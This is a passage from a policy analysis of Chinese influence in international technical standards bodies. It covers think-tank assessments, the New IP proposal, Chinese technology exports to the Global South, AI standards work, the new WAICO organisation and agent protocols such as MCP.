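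Sheehan and Feldgoise's main conclusion, which Luong doesn't mention, is that Chinese manipulation of standards bodies appears to be rare and mostly unsuccessful. They read submissions from fifteen American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, to a US government inquiry about China and standards. One described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more said the problem existed. Conversations with American standards professionals also supported the conclusion. The researchers call their finding tentative, partly because companies may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China or an overreaction in Washington.

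They do see harm in the weak proposals, which clog the committees and have driven some American companies out of ITU-T. Many firms now ignore its standards, so a Chinese success there may change little abroad, but it can matter inside China. Under World Trade Organization rules, members are supposed to base their product requirements on international standards. If China gets a domestic standard through ITU-T, it can impose that standard on foreign companies operating in China as an international one.

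### The GeoTech Center's count of votes

In 2021, the Atlantic Council's GeoTech Center found in *Standardizing the future* that there was "no cause for concern", at least for the time being, that China might exert unfair influence over standards bodies. This finding is hard to reconcile with the Hub's later warnings.

Its researchers counted the full voting members from nine countries in 39 organisations, as of July 2021. They assigned each voting company to the country of its headquarters. The United States held at least half the votes in eleven organisations, and no other country reached half in any. Americans made up 67 percent of the board that approves standards at the IEEE, a large engineering association. They also chaired 56 percent of the working groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet protocols, compared with 3 percent for China.

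The headline number depends on which organisations the researchers chose. One of the eleven is ATIS, the American partner organisation in 3GPP, where US members naturally dominate with 91 percent. The list also counts the ITU four times, once as a whole and once for each of its three sectors. Each country has one vote in the ITU and ISO, so China and the United States both score 1 percent and the comparison is uninformative.

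The exceptions are in telecoms, the field that worries the Hub. Chinese companies made up 19 percent of 3GPP's voting members and American ones 13 percent. In ITU-T, 28 percent of rapporteurs, the experts who lead work on a particular technical question, were Chinese and 4 percent were American. These posts matter because, as Sheehan and Feldgoise note, the people who write early drafts often have an outsized effect on the final standard. At ISO, by contrast, China ranked sixth in 2021 with 69 committee secretariats, slightly fewer than in 2016. The GeoTech Center's broad picture of American strength is compatible with a Chinese lead in telecoms.

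The GeoTech Center's data can't settle whether influence is unfair. Vote shares show who is present but not how they behave, and a single year's figures can't show a trend. The Center based its confidence in the standards bodies' integrity on interviews and history, including France's failure to make its colour television system, SECAM, a world standard. Several interviewees ran or worked for standards organisations, which gave them expert knowledge but also a reason to defend the system. Interviewees from law enforcement were more worried, and suspected that seemingly independent firms might act for the Chinese government.

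The GeoTech Center published the study in partnership with the American Edge Project, which it describes as a coalition for American innovators without naming the funders. Facebook helped set up the coalition in 2020, as The Washington Post reported at the time. A Facebook employee was also among the experts whose suggestions went into the recommendations, which favour more investment in American technology companies. The partnership is a reason for more caution about the recommendations, but not about the vote counts, which anyone can check against membership lists.

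### Do Chinese members vote as a bloc?

Only governments vote in the ITU, so Huawei, ZTE and China Mobile have no votes there. DFRLab's claim that Chinese members vote as a bloc in the ITU therefore can't be right if taken literally.

The ITU's approval rules also make it hard to force a standard through. When a draft Recommendation has policy or regulatory implications, the ITU consults its member states, and at least 70 percent of those that reply must agree before a meeting can consider it for approval. One government's objection at that meeting is enough to stop it.

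A weaker version of the claim is plausible. Many Chinese participants can back the same text in a study group and make it look like the consensus, and Beijing can ask friendly governments for support. The GeoTech Center notes that in the ITU, China relies on the countries that benefit most from Chinese investment. That would be a coalition of states, like the one the United States assembled when it protected the GPS band in 1997.

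The best-documented case of Chinese companies acting together comes from 3GPP, where companies do vote. (The Center for American Progress wrongly places 3GPP inside the ITU.) In 2016, 3GPP had to choose error-correcting codes for 5G. Qualcomm backed a proven method called LDPC, and Huawei backed a newer one, polar codes. According to the Center's interviewees, a Chinese government institute and the country's telecom standards association ordered all Chinese companies to support Huawei. Lenovo later said it would have preferred Qualcomm's method throughout. 3GPP chose LDPC for users' data and polar codes for control signals.

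The Center concludes that Huawei got a foothold it would not have won on merit. That goes too far, because polar codes work well on the short messages that control channels carry. Still, Lenovo's statement is good evidence that at least one company set aside its technical judgement. Sheehan and Feldgoise also cite a 2021 Wall Street Journal report that Chinese participants at two telecom standards meetings were instructed to vote for Huawei's proposal.

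When 3GPP votes, a proposal needs 71 percent of the votes cast to pass. Chinese companies make up 19 percent of the members, so even voting together they could neither pass a proposal nor block one on their own, unless many other members stayed away. They would need allies, and the Center's interviewees said that Huawei presses the operators that buy its equipment for support.

### Advice on governing the bodies

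Luong wants the United States to promote openness, transparency and consensus in both 3GPP and the ITU. Doing so means tracking who holds leadership posts, how good the contributions to ITU-T are, and how committees reach consensus. The Hub's own case lacks much of this information because it counts contributions without assessing them.

The GeoTech Center advised Washington against trying to force China out of standards bodies or manage how those bodies are organised and run. It preferred public investment in American technology, more money for the American National Standards Institute, and steady attendance by the same experts rather than larger delegations. Yet in the same study it suggested that standards bodies may need to vet participants' financial ties more carefully, which would change their processes.

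The two units disagree more about the size of the threat than about what to do. Washington can keep records of posts and proposals without changing any standards body's rules. The Center for American Progress went much further in 2020, calling for limits on consecutive terms and suggesting barring serving government officials from key ITU posts. A rule like that would also bind American and European officials, and other governments would have to agree to it.

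Sheehan and Feldgoise offer the most practical version of the Hub's idea. They propose surveying a broad range of standards professionals to find out how often and where manipulation happens, then setting up a system for allies to share reports of it. They would also subsidise smaller American companies that can't afford to take part, and speed up visas so that more meetings can take place in the United States. They warn that excluding China would probably destroy the international standards system.

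In September 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote to Futurewei, Huawei's American research affiliate, accusing it of placing Huawei-linked staff in leadership roles to promote proposals that would reshape the internet's architecture. The committee identified a Futurewei vice president who chairs ITU-T working groups and an engineer who leads several Ethernet standards efforts at the IEEE. Futurewei takes part in one ITU-T study group as an associate affiliated with the United States, so a count by country could list its staff as American. Anyone doing the kind of tracking Luong proposes would need to record each chair's employer and who owns that employer, as well as what the chair decided.

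## Policy documents and country cases on AI standards and the Global South

The best-known plan to redesign the internet's architecture is New IP, which Huawei brought to the ITU in September 2019. Two Chinese mobile operators and CAICT, a government research institute, supported it.

### New IP

The Internet Protocol (IP) gives each packet of data an address in a format that every network can read. Huawei's New IP proposal aimed to extend and redesign the protocol for future services such as holographic calls and remote surgery, according to the Internet Society. The Society is a nonprofit that includes the Internet Engineering Task Force, so it has a stake in the existing protocol. New IP would have allowed addresses of different lengths and guaranteed delivery times.

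Critics objected mainly that the new addresses would not work with the old ones, so the internet could split into separate networks running different protocols. European telecom operators feared having to replace equipment before they had recovered its cost. Some of the promised performance was also physically impossible. Light travels only 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so no protocol can deliver one-millisecond responses across the world.

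In July 2020 Huawei renamed New IP "Future Vertical Communication Networks" but kept the substance. That December, two ITU-T study groups refused to take it on and agreed to stop discussing New IP until at least March 2022. Parts of it came back in 2021, when one of the two groups received a proposal on "polymorphic networking" in March and a third group received one on the security of guaranteed-time services in September. The DNS Research Federation's *Standards* reports submissions inspired by New IP as late as July 2022.

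In September 2025, Konstantinos Komaitis warned in DFRLab's *China's bid to rewrite the internet's DNA* that New IP was lingering in the ITU's study groups "like a zombie idea". This fairly describes the years up to 2022, but the commentary gives no later example. Komaitis also argues that hosting the next WRC would help China revive New IP. This is the weakest part of the commentary, because a WRC has no authority over internet protocols. Komaitis is also wrong to call the United States "barely present" at the ITU, since an American has run the agency since 2023.

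Even if the ITU approved New IP, network operators would still have to adopt it, a problem the ITU has faced before. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes how ISO and the forerunner of ITU-T spent the 1980s developing OSI, a rival to the internet's protocols, with backing from the European Community, national telecom administrations and IBM. But the committees had to reconcile so many interests that companies found the specifications hard to implement, while the internet's protocols already worked and were gaining users. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were themselves using the internet's protocols to coordinate their work by email.

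New IP would face a far larger installed base than OSI did. An ITU standard might still matter in countries whose governments can impose it on operators. That is a real danger, but a smaller one than the loss of "the internet as we know it" that Komaitis predicts if China wins.

### The feedback loop

DFRLab's more detailed work examines Chinese technology in the countries that buy it. *Chinese Discourse Power* (Thibaut 2023) describes a "positive feedback loop" that starts when a Chinese company gets the ITU to approve a specification modelled on its own product. Many governments in the Global South have no well-funded standards body, so they adopt ITU standards ready-made, and the Chinese product already complies. Chinese loans for railways and other large projects may also require Chinese standards. Chinese officials then run training courses on how to govern the technology, which are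 also a chance to sell monitoring tools. A country that has bought the equipment and copied the rules finds it hard to change either.

A good example of the first step is the proposal by ZTE and China Mobile on "smart street light services", which the ITU adopted in June 2019. The requirements match the design of ZTE's own street light, and the suggested uses include public-safety surveillance. The evidence on agreements is weaker. Thibaut counts ninety memoranda on recognising technical standards that China had signed with 52 countries by 2019, but the memoranda don't show which standards anyone later used.

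Thibaut uses Zimbabwe as an example of the whole cycle. The Chinese Communist Party trained members of Zimbabwe's ruling party in internet controls and surveillance. In 2018 a senior Zimbabwean official confirmed that China was helping to set up a local version of the US National Security Agency. A 2019 cybercrime bill gave the government broad powers over social media. Analysts and activists traced the bill to "cyber sovereignty", China's principle that each state may control the internet within its borders. Zimbabwe first arrested journalists under the law in August 2022, ahead of the 2023 election.

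The case is weaker than it looks. The claim about the bill's origins rests on what outside observers believed, and the headline of the article cited for the security agency credits Russia and Iran as well as China. Thibaut's account of Zimbabwe also names no technical standard, so it lacks the link to standards that matters most here.

The single case of Zimbabwe shows that Chinese training, Chinese equipment and a repressive law can occur together, but not how often they do, or whether the government, which had an election to win, would have passed the law anyway. Thibaut calls Zimbabwe "rather extreme", so it is not representative of the average buyer of Chinese equipment.

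There is better evidence of admiration for the Chinese model in Tanzania. At a 2017 meeting that Tanzania co-hosted with China's internet regulator, a deputy minister praised China for blocking foreign social media and replacing them with "safe" domestic sites. In 2020, the government banned online content that "causes annoyance". Even so, a proper test would check whether internet laws diverged between countries that bought Chinese networks and similar countries that bought from Ericsson or Nokia.

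The Hub and the Atlantic Council's Scowcroft Center later published a narrower conclusion. Cole McFaul and Peter Engelke write in *Navigating the US-PRC tech competition in the Global South* (2025) that Chinese technology exports have had limited impact in democracies but may help autocrats suppress dissent.

### The Hub's three memos

The Hub's autumn 2024 memos contain much less about standards than Thibaut's report. *Assessing China's AI development and forecasting its future tech priorities* (Dohmen, 2024), from September, summarises a private workshop and does not discuss technical standards. The word "standards" appears only in "censorship standards", which refers to Chinese rules on what AI models may produce. Dohmen recommends continued American investment in AI and biotechnology, and careful management of research ties with China.

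The October memo, *Toward a coherent framework for US-China tech competition in the Global South* (Engelke and Wong, 2024), is a research plan that opens a three-year project of the Hub and the Scowcroft Center. Engelke and Wong divide the stakes of the competition into geopolitical, economic and normative, and by norms they mean political principles for governing technology. They come closest to technical standards when they discuss Huawei, which supplies about 70 percent of Africa's 4G network components. Like Luong, they argue that this gives Huawei an advantage in 5G.

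Engelke and Wong end with four research questions instead of recommendations, including what countries in the Global South want. They also acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure China's technological presence there, only a "hodgepodge" of partial indicators.

Only the November memo, *Assessing US-China tech competition in the Global South* (Dohmen 2024), gives advice on standards. It urges the United States to lead "the creation of AI standards with countries in the Global South". Dohmen wants those standards to reflect democratic values and human rights, and cites a United Nations resolution and a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics as frameworks that the United States supports. Both state principles and don't specify how to make products work together. Dohmen names no standards body or specification, so officials couldn't tell from the memo which committees to work through.

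Dohmen also lists six ways to measure who is ahead in the Global South, including investment, prices and public opinion, but none of them measures standards. The workshop's participants complained that China uses its diplomacy to promote AI training and infrastructure while presenting Western rules as a cost that poor countries can't afford. They partly shared the Chinese objection, because they also worried that governance requirements and security regulations could make American companies less competitive.

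### Where AI standards are written

ISO and IEC write AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42, which they set up in 2017. It covers terminology, risk management, data quality and the testing of AI systems. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage the AI it develops or uses, and companies can pay an auditor to certify that they comply. The committee held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018. The American National Standards Institute runs the committee's secretariat, and the committee's first chair was a senior director at Huawei.

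The ITU's AI work is more focused on telecoms and particular uses. In August 2021 it announced a Chinese-led framework for "shared machine learning", in which organisations train a model on combined data while keeping each one's records private. The state-owned operator China Telecom and a research institute, Zhejiang Laboratory, developed it with government money and technology from the Chinese company Ant Group. The Hub would expect the state funding and the use of a company's own technology, but the standard's purpose is to protect data.

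The facial recognition standards that ZTE and China Telecom proposed are more troubling because their recommended uses include police monitoring of public places. Thibaut notes that proposals from other countries, including the United States, also contain recommended uses. The risk is that a city official copies the ITU text into a tender and gets the surveillance functions along with the technical requirements, before anyone has debated those functions.

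Standards work has since begun on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using other software. Bucknall and colleagues list projects at the ITU, at CAICT and at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which openly aims to cement American dominance "at the technological frontier". China is therefore not alone in using a standards programme to promote national industry.

### Government plans since July 2025

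The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and it criticized the AI work of international bodies including the ITU. It directed the State and Commerce departments to use the US position in such bodies to promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence. The complaint about Chinese companies fits the ZTE proposals but is too broad as a description of AI standards in general.

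China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan three days later. It called for faster work on technical standards for safety, industry and ethics through the ITU, ISO and IEC. Both governments were thus planning to compete inside the existing organisations. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), at the same conference in Shanghai.

Xi Jinping has repeatedly linked WAICO to standards. Fudan University reports that at a summit in November 2025, Xi hoped it would promote cooperation on "development strategies, governance rules and technological standards". In the July 2026 speech launching the organisation, Xi called for countries to coordinate in the same three areas and for recognition of the United Nations' role, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). Xi also promised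 developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Training is a step in Thibaut's loop, although the number of places doesn't show what the courses will teach.

Accounts of WAICO's purpose differ. RCC, a telecoms organisation of mostly post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's main functions. Caixin Global (2026) likewise describes an ambition to lead on AI standards, and notes that WAICO operates outside the UN system. But SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) gives WAICO's three priorities as training and access, matching suppliers with users, and support for the UN. SESEC, which represents European standards organisations in China, considers it an open question whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards.

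Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and eight more joined within weeks. The 37 include Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Tanzania, but not India, Nigeria or Zimbabwe. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. Three days later, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, said China was the first to ratify, and promised to get the organisation running. WAICO is too new to have a record on standards. Its members could agree on positions before ITU or ISO meetings, but they are far short of a majority in either body.

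### From 5G to AI

Dohmen argues that AI differs from 5G because American companies lead in AI, whereas China leads in 5G. A more lasting difference is that every 5G phone has to follow 3GPP's specifications, while a company can sell an AI model without any standards committee's approval. A management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 also does not earn anyone a royalty on each copy of the model.

Agents need a common way to connect to other software, and one company's method spread without a formal standard. The American developer Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a format through which agents use outside tools, in November 2024. Its rival OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025. By February 2026 there were over 70,000 potential MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. The internet took about two decades to reach a comparable number of hosts, according to Bucknall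 and colleagues. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to a foundation it had set up with OpenAI, Google and others.

Bucknall and colleagues do not analyze geopolitics, but object that a few people and companies control a protocol that could become critical infrastructure. A government in Africa or Latin America might reasonably prefer the ITU, where it has a vote. That gives China an audience for its complaints about American dominance, however good or bad its own proposals are.

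Chinese companies can also bypass the committees by letting anyone download their models. Xinhua puts total downloads of China's open models at more than 10 billion, though this doesn't show how many people use them. Political rules can spread with the models. McFaul and Engelke found that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, refused to answer a question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown even for users outside China, though no international standard required it to refuse. Developers who download an open model can retrain it to answer, but many users will use it unchanged.

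The advantage of having built the network is the part of the 5G pattern most likely to carry over to AI. AI services need data centres and fast connections, and McFaul and Engelke count more than 750 Chinese-financed digital infrastructure projects in 122 countries between 2000 and 2021. They also examined the overseas AI projects of fifteen large Chinese technology companies in Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. Huawei and ZTE, which also sell networks, accounted for nearly 40 percent of those projects. These figures don't show that the networks won them the AI contracts, because both companies already had sales offices and government contacts in these regions and might have sold AI there anyway.

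A contest over standards like the one in 5G is most likely in agent protocols, because agent products have to work together. The ITU and CAICT are developing their own agent standards, but MCP already has many users. Unless governments make the new standards compulsory, the ITU and CAICT are in much the same position as the OSI committees in the 1980s.
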